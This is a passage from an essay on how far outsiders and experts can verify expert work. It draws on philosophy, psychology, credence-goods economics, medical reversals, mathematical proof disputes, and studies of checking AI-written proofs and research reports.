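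He was fluent enough to pass as a practitioner and to rank groups of answers, but not to judge each answer reliably. Neither test required him to find an error in a calculation, and he would probably miss one unless the result looked strange to him. He resembles the Japanese lawyer, who could spot a nonsensical clause in the contract but not a plausible mistranslation. His case supports the view that a verifier needs some expertise but less than the producer, although his own expertise took years to acquire and faded when he stopped going to meetings.

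### Fields that only insiders can judge

How well an outsider can judge experts also depends on the field. In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls a field *obvious* if it produces results that an average adult can judge, and *subtle* if it doesn't. Outsiders can sometimes assess a subtle field through an obvious one. Nguyen can't judge particle physics, for example, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and anyone can see that their reactors and bombs work. A subtle field with no such link is a *cognitive island*, where people need expertise to find the experts. He thinks morality and the arts are likely examples.

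Aeronautical engineering is one of his obvious fields. Passengers who can't follow the calculations know that aircraft rarely crash, so they have reason to trust the profession and the licences it awards. This evidence is strong because so many aircraft fly and crashes are hard to hide, but it is weaker for a new design that has hardly flown. American regulators certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017, and within about two years two of the aircraft had crashed, killing 346 people. Passengers couldn't have learned from the industry's good safety record that the 737 MAX had a dangerous flaw in its control software.

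Free jazz is much harder to judge. Suppose a festival organiser with no ear for it has to choose between two saxophonists. The organiser could ask each to repeat a melody, which would expose anyone who had never learned the instrument, and could check sales figures to see who was more popular. To find out who improvises better, the organiser would have to ask jazz musicians, and would need to know which ones to ask. The organiser could at least play recordings to several critics without naming the players and see whether the critics agree, much as NeurIPS did with its two committees. Agreement would show that the critics were responding to something in the music, though they might all have learned the same bad taste.

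Fields can also become easier for outsiders to judge. Nguyen says he can't tell a good proof in number theory from mechanically generated garbage. Anyone with a suitable computer can now do so if the proof is in a formal language, as the checks of the Riemann proof showed, but such a check doesn't show which theorems are worth proving.

The philosopher Michael Cholbi argued that moral experts are no use to the people who need them, since only another expert could identify one and experts don't need advice. Nguyen replies that most people are neither complete novices nor perfect experts. He imagines an academic adviser who keeps challenging a student's opinions with new arguments. The student couldn't have come up with these arguments but, after thinking them over, can usually recognise that they are better than the original reasons. The student can then reasonably infer that the adviser is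 the better thinker.

Students who judge experts by their arguments need fairly good judgement already. People with poor judgement will find bad arguments persuasive, trust whoever supplies them, and become more confident in their mistakes. Nguyen calls this a *runaway echo chamber*, and thinks it can trap honest people who work hard to get things right. Experts also can't settle disputes in a field where only experts can recognise other experts, because each side will choose experts who share its outlook.

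### Anderson's more hopeful test

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson is more optimistic about science. In 2011 she argued that anyone with a high-school education and access to the web can judge which scientists to believe, even on a technical question such as whether people are warming the climate. She proposed looking at four things:

- *Expertise.* Researchers who publish in the field count for more than scientists from other fields, and its leaders count for most.
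- *Honesty.* Warning signs include conflicts of interest, faked data and a habit of misrepresenting opponents.
- *Responsibility.* Good scientists answer criticism, share their data and submit their work for peer review before announcing it to the press.
- *Consensus.* Laypeople should suspend judgement until the great majority of a diverse group of trustworthy experts agree, and then accept what they say despite a few dissenters.

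The 2015 imitation game gives her ranking of expertise some support, since physicists from neighbouring fields did only slightly better than the social scientists. Collins is an exception, because he outscored those physicists by six points even though her ranking would place him well below them.

Anderson thinks laypeople can often tell whether a scientist is answering criticism without knowing the subject. In her example, someone who denies evolution says there are no fossils of animals in transition between species. A palaeontologist lists a series of fossils leading from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, and the denier just repeats the original claim. Any listener can see that this is no answer. But Anderson notes that if the denier had said two of the animals on the list were reptiles, the reply would at least have had the form of a reasoned answer. That reply would have been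 false, but a layperson would have to know or look up some zoology to find out. Laypeople can therefore spot someone who ignores objections more easily than someone who invents replies to them.

Her condition that the experts be diverse helps with the problem of copied opinions. Other philosophers doubt that a consensus is as easy to find as she suggests. She tells laypeople to consult reviews of the research and surveys of experts, and to check whether a survey's questions were biased and its sample representative, but many people never learn these skills at school. On a well-studied question, a statement from a national academy of sciences can save them much of that work. With a vaccine against a new disease, people may have to decide whether to take it before there is a consensus.

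The case of Joe Weber, a pioneer of gravitational-wave detection, shows why non-experts have to rely so heavily on consensus. In 1992 he wrote to his representatives in Congress that, according to his new theory, his cheap detectors were so sensitive that the large, expensive ones other physicists wanted would be a waste of money. A politician who looked him up would have found an experienced researcher in the right field. Most specialists didn't believe him, but a politician couldn't have worked out why from the physics. Collins thinks that in such cases decision-makers can only go by the opinion of mainstream institutions.

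### Trusting a translator and checking a translation

Choosing an expert well justifies trusting the source, but that is weaker than verifying a particular piece of work. Suppose the director learns that the translator gets 98% of clauses right. If the mistakes fall at random, the chance that all hundred clauses of the parts contract are right is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. To have a 90% chance of a perfect contract, the director would need a translator who gets about 999 clauses in a thousand right. Establishing that with 95% confidence would take a record of about 3,000 clauses without a mistake. A reviser who compared the translation with the original could find the mistakes in this contract, whatever the translator's record.

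A track record is also weak evidence about work that the producer has a special reason to falsify. A translator who has been honest for twenty years could still accept a bribe to change one clause, and an adversarial producer might do good work for years to earn the trust that makes a later falsification possible.

Relying on the source can also lead people to reject good work. In 1996 Weber published a paper claiming that gravitational waves he had recorded years earlier matched bursts of gamma rays. Collins asked physicists in the field what they thought of it and found that he was the only person who had read it. They ignored the paper because Weber's reputation had fallen so far. Yet it looked respectable, and in 2015 it passed the automatic screening of the main preprint server for physics. As Weber's peers, the physicists could have checked the paper. They were probably right not to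 spend time on it, but they would also have ignored it if it had been correct.

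## Work that only experts can recognise as correct

Joe Weber's fellow physicists could have checked the paper they ignored, but a politician could not have, even with a year to study it and a good library. The psychologist David Dunning (2011) offers a simple explanation in *The Dunning–Kruger Effect*. Judging whether a sentence is grammatical takes the same knowledge as writing a grammatical one, so someone without that knowledge makes mistakes and can't see them. If this holds for expert work in general, checking it requires expertise. Expertise might still not be enough, because an expert can read a wrong proof and approve it.

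### Questions that defeated a web search

In 2023 David Rein and colleagues tested how far intelligence and the internet can replace expertise. Their test, GPQA, has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists wrote the questions and revised them after other specialists in the same field had tried them and suggested changes. Then highly skilled people from other fields tried them, so a physicist might get a question on organic chemistry. These non-experts could search the web freely and spent an average of more than half an hour on each question.

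*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that non-experts chose the right answer 34% of the time. Guessing among the four options would have given 25%. Experts who had a PhD in the field, or were working towards one, scored 65%, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes recognised in retrospect. If a person knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, the expected score is k + (1 − k)/4, which would mean the non-experts knew about 12% of the answers and the experts about 53%.

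GPQA is a multiple-choice test, so people taking it only have to recognise the right answer. This makes it unusually direct evidence that some answers are very hard to recognise without training in the field. It is weaker evidence of how common such answers are, because its question writers earned bonuses for questions that experts got right and non-experts got wrong. The non-experts also saw only the four options, with no argument for any of them.

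For these questions, expertise was close to necessary but not sufficient, since the experts missed about a third.

Rein and colleagues hoped GPQA would help people study how to get truthful answers from AI systems that surpass human experts, an aim that *Safetywashing* (2024) quotes. AI systems now surpass experts, at least on GPQA. OpenAI reports that GPT-4 scored 39% when the test was released, against an expert baseline of 70%. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* listed GPT-6 Astra first, with 96.3% on the 198 hardest questions. Vals AI reports in *GPQA Diamond* that it has stopped running the test on new models because performance has saturated.

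(Artificial Analysis also attaches the 65% and 34% to those 198 questions, but they describe the full set. The smaller set contains only questions that the experts answered correctly and at most one of three non-experts did, so it can't be used to measure the gap between the two groups.)

Suppose an expert who is right 70% of the time checks a model that is right 96.3% of the time by answering the same questions and comparing answers. If their mistakes are independent, only the model will be right on about 29% of the questions (0.963 × 0.3), and only the expert will be right on about 2.6% (0.037 × 0.7). An expert who overruled the model at every disagreement would replace about eleven right answers with wrong ones for every mistake corrected. Disagreement with the expert is therefore weak evidence that the model is wrong, though the expert may still catch a particular error by examining the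 model's reasoning.

### Marking other people's tests

GPQA compares people from different fields, while *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (Kruger and Dunning, 1999) compares stronger and weaker students on the same material. In one study, 84 Cornell undergraduates took a 20-question grammar test. Each question showed a sentence with part of it underlined, and students either accepted that part or picked one of four rewordings. The weakest quarter got 9.2 questions right on average but believed they had got 12.9. They placed their score at the 61st percentile, though it was at the 10th.

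Four to six weeks later, the researchers invited back the weakest and strongest quarters of the students. Each one estimated how many answers were right on five other students' tests. The weak students' estimates were off by about 3.5 marks per test, compared with 1.8 for the strong students. The average correlation between a student's estimates and the true scores was 0.37 in the weak group and 0.66 in the strong group.

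The students then looked at their own tests again. The strong ones raised their estimates of where they ranked after seeing how badly others did. The weak ones had also seen better answers than their own, but they didn't lower their estimates and, if anything, raised them slightly.

A simple model shows why better answers might not help. Suppose a grader marks every test using their own answers as the key, and wrong answers are spread evenly over the four wrong options. If the grader is right on a share q of the questions and the other student on a share p, the test gets a share pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)/4 of the marks. With the average scores of the two groups, that gives:

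| | Weak grader | Strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| Grader's own score | 9.2 | 16.4 |
| Marks for a test with 20 right answers | 9.2 | 16.4 |
| Marks for a test with 10 right answers | 6.0 | 8.7 |

To the weak grader, the perfect test looks wrong on more than half the questions and only about three marks better than the mediocre one. A student who made all the same mistakes as the grader would get full marks. Real graders are less naive than the model assumes. Under the model, weak students would underrate an average test by about six marks. They did not underrate it by that much, so they must have allowed for some of their own uncertainty.

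In a talk on what he calls the flawed evaluator, Dunning suggests that people often fail to notice genius in those around them. He and Jeremy Cone called this the Cassandra quandary, after the prophetess whom nobody believed. A layperson can catch a bad adviser who says something the layperson knows to be false, but advice that goes beyond the layperson's knowledge can look just like a mistake.

Some of the best evidence in Dunning's 2011 chapter comes from nursing. First-year students dressed a wound, then watched a video of themselves doing it alongside an instructor. The students spotted about three mistakes that could have contaminated the wound, while the instructors spotted more than six. Both watched the same video, so the instructors had no extra information about what had happened. The students' ability to check was also very uneven. They caught 92% of the errors with gloves, but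 only 15% of those with swabs and 24% of those with cleaning solutions, so a hospital could not have used their success with gloves to judge how well they checked swabs.

### How much of the effect is statistical

Critics have focused on the self-ratings. *Unskilled, unaware, or both?* (2002), by Joachim Krueger and Ross Mueller, explains them by two ordinary facts. Most people think they are better than average. The lowest scorers on any test also include people who were unlucky that day, and their self-ratings don't reflect the bad luck.

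This could produce the famous pattern. If every student, good or bad, claimed to be at the 65th percentile, the bottom quarter would overrate themselves by about 52 points and the top quarter would underrate themselves by about 23. The weak students would look far more deluded, although nobody in the example has any insight into their own ability. Krueger and Mueller looked for evidence that differences in self-insight explained the errors and found none. Katherine Burson and colleagues later showed that on tasks people find difficult, nearly everyone rates themselves low, so the best performers are the most wrong.

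Dunning replies that correcting for luck in the scores makes little difference, and that weak performers also overestimate how many questions they got right, an estimate that doesn't involve comparing themselves with anyone. In another study, he and his colleagues offered students $100 for guessing their own score exactly, but nobody did, and the offer didn't make their guesses more accurate.

The statistical objection seems to explain part of the self-rating result, and perhaps most of it. It does much less to undermine the finding that matters for verification, which is that weak students marked *other* people's tests badly. But that finding comes from only 36 students, and the grammar test was multiple choice, so taking it and marking it were nearly the same task. People who were bad at one would be expected to be bad at the other. The result can't be extended to work such as the Jacobian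 counterexample, where finding the answer and confirming it take quite different skills.

Kruger and Dunning also found that the missing skill can be quick to learn. In their last study, 140 students solved logic puzzles about cards. One puzzle shows four cards marked A, 7, B and 4, and asks which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an odd number on the other. The answer is A and 4, since only a vowel paired with an even number would break the rule. Half the students then had about ten minutes of training in this kind of reasoning, which helped the weak ones recognise how badly they had done. Some expertise was necessary, but the students could acquire it in one short session, and no comparably short course exists for GPQA's chemistry questions.

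### Repairs the customer can't judge

The translated contract is a *credence good*, a term that the economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced in 1973. The term also covers work that the buyer may not have needed, such as their example of removing an appendix. The patient feels the same afterwards whether or not the organ was diseased. The surgeon who says the operation is necessary is also paid to perform it, so even an able producer of a credence good has a reason to be dishonest.

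Loukas Balafoutas and colleagues measured cheating by drivers on 348 taxi rides in Athens in 2013. Undercover passengers made the same trips while posing as locals, Greeks from elsewhere or foreigners. Drivers took significantly longer detours with passengers who seemed not to know the city. Passengers who seemed not to know the tariff system were about 15 percentage points more likely to get a manipulated bill, such as one with an invented surcharge.

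In a 2016 study, Rudolf Kerschbamer and colleagues took computers with the same fault to different repair shops in Austria. The average bill was about €70. It rose by more than 80% when the customer mentioned that insurance would pay, mainly because shops replaced parts that were fine and charged for hours they hadn't worked. The insured customers knew no less about computers than the others, but the shops expected them to check the bill less closely.

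A taxi passenger who knows the streets can notice a detour without being able to drive, and a phone map now supplies most of that knowledge. A driver may also avoid detours if he only believes the passenger knows the way. So a buyer can be protected by much less expertise than the seller has. But even high expertise doesn't guarantee protection, because a computer engineer who leaves a machine at a repair shop can't tell how long the repair took.

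Several arrangements protect buyers who know nothing:

- *Separate diagnosis from repair.* A mechanic who only inspects cars earns nothing from a long list of faults.
- *Make the seller liable.* The shop pays if the machine still doesn't work. This stops it from doing too little, though not from doing too much.
- *Equalise the profit.* Suppose a new cable costs a shop €10 and a new circuit board €60. If it charges €40 and €120, it earns €30 more by claiming that the board has failed. If it charges €40 and €90, it earns €30 either way and has no reason to lie about which part is broken.

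The last arrangement works only if the customer can tell which part the shop fitted, since a shop that fitted the cable and billed for the board would earn €80. It also needs someone, such as an insurer or a regulator, who knows the shop's costs.

In a 2011 study, Uwe Dulleck, Rudolf Kerschbamer and Matthias Sutter tested the effects of liability, verification, reputation and competition in a laboratory market with 936 participants. In theory, either holding sellers liable or letting buyers verify which service they had received should have been enough to make sellers provide the right one. In the experiment, liability helped a great deal, but verification hardly helped at all. Reputation also had little effect. Competition lowered prices, but without liability it didn't get more buyers the service they needed.

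Buyers of credence goods often don't need expertise themselves, but the substitutes for it depend on somebody eventually recognising a failure. It is obvious when a computer won't start, but a mistranslated clause can go unnoticed if it never leads to a dispute, so making the translator liable would do little for the director with the Japanese contract. Paying a reviser a fixed fee to look for errors would do more. The director could test the reviser by asking a third person to plant ten errors in the contract and counting how many the reviser finds. The repair experiment worked similarly, because the researchers knew in advance what was wrong with the computers.

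### An AI proof that five mathematicians read

Peers can read the work itself, so they need fewer of these arrangements. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A 100 by 100 square grid with unit spacing has 19,800 such pairs. Some rescaled grids do slightly better, but mathematicians expected that nothing could do much better, meaning that for any fixed δ above 0, the number of pairs would stay below n^(1+δ) once n was large enough. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had found an infinite family of point sets that exceeds this bound for some fixed δ.

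An outsider can understand the question but can't check the answer by counting, whereas a pupil can check the Jacobian counterexample by substituting numbers. The conjecture concerns what happens as n grows without limit, so no single arrangement refutes it, and a checker has to follow a proof about a whole family of arrangements. The growth might also be too slow to see by counting. If δ were 0.01, the factor n^δ would reach 10 only when n was 10¹⁰⁰, which is more points than there are atoms in the observable universe.

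Noga Alon, Thomas Bloom, Timothy Gowers, Daniel Litt and Will Sawin checked the proof and published what they called a "short, digested, human-verified version" on the day of the announcement. They had presumably seen the proof earlier, so the date doesn't show how quickly they checked it. According to Kallel and El Louadi, the five mathematicians traced its crucial ideas to earlier work by others, much of it about number theory rather than points in the plane. A specialist in Erdős's kind of geometry might therefore have struggled to check the proof alone. Sawin later worked out an explicit value for the improvement, and Gowers indicated that he would recommend the result for the *Annals of Mathematics*.

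Expertise was necessary here because OpenAI hadn't published a version that a proof kernel could check instead. It was also sufficient, in that the right five experts settled the matter. It helped that the argument was short enough to digest, that it used ideas they could look up, and that they wanted to understand it. Kallel and El Louadi contrast the five experts' work with the dispute over OpenAI's result on Connes's conjecture in August, which nobody of that standing had volunteered to referee.

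### Convincing proofs with mistakes in them

Expert readers sometimes misjudge work at first. In First Proof, in early 2026, a group of mathematicians set AI systems ten questions from their unpublished research that they had already answered. One of OpenAI's attempts initially seemed likely to be correct. Sienicki and Sienicki report that it was downgraded only after experts and the wider community criticised it. Both the first judgement and the correction came from people who knew a lot of mathematics, so general ability doesn't explain the difference. The critics probably knew that area of the subject better or read the attempt more suspiciously.

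Terence Tao thinks AI has made this sort of mistake more likely. In Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*, he explains that bad mathematicians used to write badly too, and would emphasise the wrong things. A referee could therefore learn something from the style before checking any steps. AI systems write fluently whether or not the argument works, and Tao warns that "they will always look convincing". An expert who unknowingly relied on style may now be a worse judge than before, despite knowing just as much mathematics.

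Human proofs can also impress experts and be wrong. Andrew Wiles presented his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in lectures at Cambridge in 1993, and the audience applauded. A reviewer then found a serious flaw that took about another year to repair. Competent listeners missed it because a lecture shows the plan of a proof, and the flaw was in a detail that only someone going through the manuscript step by step would reach.

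### When the experts disagree

In August 2012, Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted four papers, about 500 pages in all, that claimed to prove the abc conjecture. The conjecture implies that when a + b = c and the numbers share no common factor, c is very rarely much larger than the product of the different primes that divide a, b and c. The sum 1 + 8 = 9 is a small exception, since the only primes are 2 and 3, and their product is 6. The statement is short, but Mochizuki's proof used a theory he had developed largely alone over many years, with its own vocabulary. Most number theorists who tried to read it gave up.

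Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent a week in Kyoto in March 2018 discussing Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture with him. They concluded that the proof of Corollary 3.12 had a gap that no small change could repair. Mochizuki answered that they had misunderstood the theory by treating several objects as identical when it requires them to be distinct. A journal of which Mochizuki was chief editor published the papers in 2021. He took no part in the decision, but publication persuaded few of the doubters, and the two sides still disagree.

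Scholze's verdict would have ended the dispute if ability in number theory were enough to judge the proof. Mochizuki's supporters say that judging it requires mastery of his theory, which takes years of study. They may be right, but nearly everyone who claims such mastery accepts the proof, and people who study the theory and remain unconvinced are liable to be told that they haven't understood it. If accepting the proof becomes the test of understanding, agreement among the people who pass is very weak evidence that the proof is correct.

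This dispute is an example of Nguyen's cognitive island in mathematics, one of the most exact subjects. Outsiders can count opinions or ask who has a stake in the outcome, as Goldman suggests, and most would side with Scholze and Stix, but they still wouldn't know that the proof fails. A formal proof of Corollary 3.12 would settle the question. A failed attempt to write one would be less conclusive, because the defenders could blame the people who tried.

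Expertise is necessary for taking any useful part in this argument, and plainly not sufficient for ending it.

### Specialists and planted errors

Proofs are meant to contain everything a reader needs, but most expert writing relies on other sources, so checking it means finding and reading them. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested how well specialists do this with research reports written by AI systems.

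PhD-level researchers in subjects such as public health and control theory each proposed six research questions in an area where they had published a peer-reviewed paper as first author. AI systems wrote a report on each question, and each researcher chose the three reports they felt most confident about checking. The researcher then decided whether the scientific literature supported each sampled sentence.

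Huang and colleagues had hidden sentences with known answers among the rest. They made most of these by taking a real sentence and adding a kind of error that AI systems make, such as misattributing a citation or swapping a cause with its effect. They could build the test without being specialists because they had added the errors themselves and so knew those sentences were wrong. They told the specialists that there were hidden tests and that full payment depended on passing them.

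The specialists judged 60.8% of the hidden sentences correctly, although they reported high confidence. Of the 143 hidden sentences, 120 contained planted errors, so someone who rejected every sentence without reading it would have scored 84%. If the scoring distinguished only supported sentences from unsupported ones, the specialists got about 56 wrong. Only 23 of the hidden sentences were true, so the specialists must have approved at least 33 planted errors.

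The checkers were peers in nearly every sense, working in their own fields with an incentive to be careful. The result is strong evidence that expertise isn't sufficient for verifying expert work. It is weaker evidence about the checkers' knowledge, because checking a single sentence properly can take hours and each report had 40 sampled sentences. A specialist with a week for each sentence would surely have done better, but nobody checks reports that way.

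The specialists then reviewed the sentences again, this time with an AI system's verdict and its evidence. They could keep their own judgement or accept the system's if its evidence was stronger. Over three rounds with increasingly capable systems, their accuracy rose to 90.9%. They weren't simply deferring to the system. In the first round, they switched about 80% of the time when they had been wrong and the system was right, and kept their judgement about 83% of the time when they had been right and the system was wrong. Apparently they could recognise good evidence much more reliably than they could find it, and Leike's argument depends on this pattern.

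But Huang and colleagues didn't ask any outsiders to compare the same evidence, so the experiment can't show that the second task required the specialists' training. There is some reason to doubt that it did, because when AI systems did the comparison instead, the combined verdicts were more accurate than those of the system under review, and a weaker system reviewing a stronger one did about as well as the reverse. Huang and colleagues infer that the limit was the available evidence, not skill in weighing it.

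In that first round, the specialists and the system were both wrong about 11% of the hidden sentences, and the specialists corrected none of them.

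## Correctness that shows only years later

The specialists in Huang and colleagues' study approved planted errors that published evidence already contradicted. For other work, the evidence doesn't exist yet or nobody knows where to look for it, so even a peer can't tell whether the work is correct when the producer delivers it.

The delay has three causes. Sometimes the effects take time. Nobody can confirm in 2026 that a forecast for 2050 is right, or that a new sea wall will last sixty years. Sometimes the flaw is rare or hidden, like the dropped exception in clause 14, which does no harm until a dispute depends on it. Sometimes the field lacks an idea needed to test the work. In 1935 Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen argued that quantum mechanics describes the world incompletely, but physicists knew of no experiment that could bear on their argument until John Bell worked one out in 1964.

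A slow effect eventually shows if somebody keeps records. A hidden flaw can stay hidden indefinitely if nobody looks in the right place, and looking harder doesn't help if the field lacks the necessary idea.

### Kempe's two swaps

The four colour theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that regions sharing a border have different colours. Alfred Kempe, a London barrister who had studied mathematics at Cambridge, announced a proof in July 1879. According to MacTutor's *The four colour theorem*, the mathematician Story read the paper and simplified it before the *American Journal of Mathematics* published it. Kempe received great acclaim, and the Royal Society elected him a Fellow.

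Every map has a region with at most five neighbours. Kempe's plan was to colour the rest of the map and then free a colour for that region. Suppose it has four neighbours, coloured red, yellow, green and blue in that order around it:

1. Start at the red neighbour and trace all the red and green regions connected to it.
2. If they don't reach the green neighbour, swap red and green among them. The red neighbour turns green, and the last region can be red.
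3. If they do reach it, they form a wall between the yellow and blue neighbours. The same trick then works with yellow and blue.

Kempe's argument is correct for a region with four neighbours. With five, he sometimes needed two colour swaps. Each was valid alone, but the first could break the chain of regions that the second relied on, and two touching regions could both end up red.

Percy Heawood, a lecturer at Durham, pointed out Kempe's error in 1890, in a paper he described as "rather destructive than constructive". He also proved that five colours always suffice. Kempe reported the error to the London Mathematical Society himself and said he couldn't correct it. Charles de la Vallée Poussin found the same error in 1896, apparently without knowing of Heawood's paper.

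Testing the theorem on maps could not have exposed the mistake during those eleven years, because the theorem is true. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with the help of a computer. Somebody had to find the fault in Kempe's argument itself. Confirming the fault is far easier, because anybody who can follow Kempe's instructions can try them with four colours on a map where they fail.

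### A contradiction that nobody resolved

In 1991 Mikhail Kapranov and Vladimir Voevodsky published a claimed proof that strict ∞-groupoids can describe every shape, if stretching and bending are ignored. These groupoids are algebraic structures that record points, paths between points, deformations of one path into another, and so on. Carlos Simpson's *Homotopy types of strict 3-groupoids* (1998) showed that they can't describe even the surface of a sphere.

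The central step is short. A strict structure has two ways of combining deformations, written here as ∘ and ∗, which satisfy

(a ∘ b) ∗ (c ∘ d) = (a ∗ c) ∘ (b ∗ d).

It also has a deformation e that changes nothing. For deformations that start and end at a path that stays still, putting e into the formula in two different places gives

a ∗ b = (a ∘ e) ∗ (e ∘ b) = (a ∗ e) ∘ (e ∗ b) = a ∘ b,

a ∗ b = (e ∘ a) ∗ (b ∘ e) = (e ∗ b) ∘ (a ∗ e) = b ∘ a.

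In the strict structure, a ∘ b and b ∘ a are exactly equal. On a sphere they are equal only up to a further deformation, which carries information about the sphere that the strict structure loses.

Simpson couldn't say where the earlier proof went wrong. According to *Weak identity arrows in higher categories*, he concluded that one of the two papers must contain an error. An outsider could have reached the same conclusion because the results contradicted each other, but the contradiction didn't show which result to believe.

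Voevodsky, who won a Fields Medal in 2002, remained sure until autumn 2013 that a result he had published with Kapranov was correct. In *Univalent Foundations* (2014), he recalls that when an objection was raised, the two had already considered a similar one and convinced each other that it didn't apply. Other mathematicians stopped using the result, but none of them came forward to challenge the pair, which he attributes partly to their strong reputations.

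By 2017 most people in the field seem to have sided with Simpson, but *Non-unital polygraphs form a presheaf category* (2017) describes the location of the mistake as still unclear. *Regular polygraphs and the Simpson conjecture* (2018) traces it to pasting diagrams, which show how the pieces of such a structure fit together. Kapranov and Voevodsky had underestimated how complicated these diagrams can be. The flaw stayed hidden for 27 years, probably in part because finding it required a better theory of the diagrams.

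Another of Voevodsky's mistakes worried him more. Several groups of mathematicians had studied and used a paper he wrote in 1992–93. In 1999–2000 he lectured on it while Pierre Deligne, also a Fields medallist, took notes and checked every step, and only then did Voevodsky discover that a key lemma was false. He managed to prove a weaker lemma that was enough for every application. In his view, when a trusted author writes a technical argument that resembles correct ones, readers hardly ever check it in detail. The readers were his peers, so they presumably had the skill to find the error but saw no reason to go through every line. (He turned to formal proof as a remedy.)

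### Treatments that doctors had to abandon

A medical reversal occurs when a study finds that an established practice is no better than an older or lesser alternative. *A decade of reversal* (Prasad, Vandross and colleagues, 2013) reviewed the 2,044 original articles that one leading journal published over ten years. Of the 363 that tested an established practice, 146 (40%) reversed it, 138 (38%) supported it and 79 were inconclusive.

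Later reviews found smaller shares. Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019), in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, examined 3,017 trials and found 396 reversals among the 1,644 that concerned established practices, or 24%. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* covers cancer journals from 2009 to 2018 and reports 64 reversals among 495 such trials, or 13%.

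These figures don't measure the share of all medical practice that is wrong, because researchers are more likely to test treatments they already doubt, and leading journals may prefer surprising results. Some of the reversals are also debatable. Herrera-Perez and colleagues count breast screening for women in their forties as a reversal, based on a trial in which the screened group's risk of dying of breast cancer was 0.83 times that of the other group. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.66 to 1.04, so the trial was compatible with anything from a third fewer breast cancer deaths to no benefit.

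Still, hundreds of treatments stayed in use for years among people trained to judge them. National guidelines, for example, recommended thigh-length compression stockings to prevent blood clots after a stroke. In a trial of about 2,500 patients, 10% of those with stockings developed clots, and 10.5% of those without. A doctor who put stockings on twenty patients would typically see two clots and eighteen apparent successes, and would have seen about the same without them. Only a comparison group could show the doctor that the stockings didn't help, and only a large one could rule out a modest benefit.

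Other effects took years to appear. In 2005 American regulators approved an eye implant for uveitis, an inflammation that can damage sight. A trial compared the implant with drugs that act on the whole body. After seven years, the implant group's change in vision since the start of the trial was about seven letters worse on an eye chart than the drug group's. *JAMA* published that result in 2017.

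### Good work that experts passed over

Correct work can also take years to be recognized. Every whole number above 1 splits into primes in only one way. Mathematicians can build larger number systems by adding the square root of a negative number, but most lose this property. By 1934 they knew nine that keep it and had proved there could be at most one more. Kurt Heegner, a radio engineer in Berlin with no university post, published a proof in 1952 that there is no tenth.

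Number theorists thought Heegner's 1952 proof had a serious gap, partly because it relied on older work they didn't fully trust. Heegner died in 1965, before Alan Baker and Harold Stark published accepted proofs in 1966 and 1967. When Stark went back to Heegner's paper, he found that the supposed gap was small and easy to fill. The experts knew enough to discover this in 1952, but they gave too little credit to an unknown author. Voevodsky's readers made the opposite mistake with a famous one.

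A search for neglected papers suggests that long delays in recognition are not especially rare. In 2015 Qing Ke and colleagues searched 22 million papers for ones that had few citations for decades and then a great many. Citations of Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on summarising many measurements with a few rose sharply around 2002, and those of Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen's paper did so around 1994.

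Citations measure how much people use a paper, not whether it is correct. Mathematicians could have checked Pearson's method in 1901, but it became much more useful once scientists had computers and large datasets. Einstein and his colleagues' paper eventually inspired a great deal of physics, yet experiments since the 1970s have given evidence against the kind of complete description Einstein hoped for. Ke and colleagues' method also can't find good papers that everybody still ignores.

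### Experts who never find out

Late results also affect checkers. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) sets out when to trust an expert's intuition. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that intuitive judgements go wrong, while Klein had studied fire commanders whose judgements were impressively good. They expected to disagree but agreed on two conditions. The situation must offer cues that reliably predict the outcome, and the expert must have had enough opportunity to learn them, which usually requires good feedback.

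Nurses in intensive care for newborns meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back, though at first they couldn't explain how. They soon learned from the tests whether they were right. By contrast, a personnel officer who rejects a candidate never sees how that person would have done in the job.

People can even learn the wrong lesson from experience. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who accurately predicted which patients would develop typhoid. He was infecting them himself by examining their tongues with unwashed hands, so all the feedback he got, though plentiful, seemed to confirm his skill.

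Kahneman and Klein cite a review by James Shanteau that found expertise among livestock judges, astronomers and test pilots, but poor performance among stockbrokers, court judges and intelligence analysts. Auditors did well at some tasks and badly at others. Experts can't easily tell when their intuitions are wrong, since a wrong intuition can feel as convincing as a right one. In the Israeli army, Kahneman felt sure he could predict which candidates would make good officers, and still felt sure after statistics showed that his assessments were nearly worthless.

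This argument applies more to intuition than to calculation. An engineer can calculate a beam's load without having watched the beam for thirty years, because many quicker tests have confirmed the physics. The engineer's judgment is less reliable on things the calculation leaves out, such as how a new type of concrete will age.

### Forecasts that took 25 years to score

Long-range political forecasting seems to meet neither condition. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock analysed forecasts by 284 experts, mostly looking one to five years ahead. Specialists struggled to do better than experts from other fields. Kahneman and Klein took this to show that long-term forecasting is "simply impossible". But Tetlock has since complained that readers exaggerated how badly his experts did, and the book had no results for forecasts beyond five years.

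He had collected a few, however, and by 2022 he could score them. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, report on 13 people who made forecasts in 1988 and 34 who did so in 1997. They estimated how likely each of about twenty countries or groups was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about borders and secession. The average Brier scores, where lower is better, were:

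| Years ahead | Nuclear weapons: specialists | Nuclear weapons: others | Borders: specialists | Borders: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

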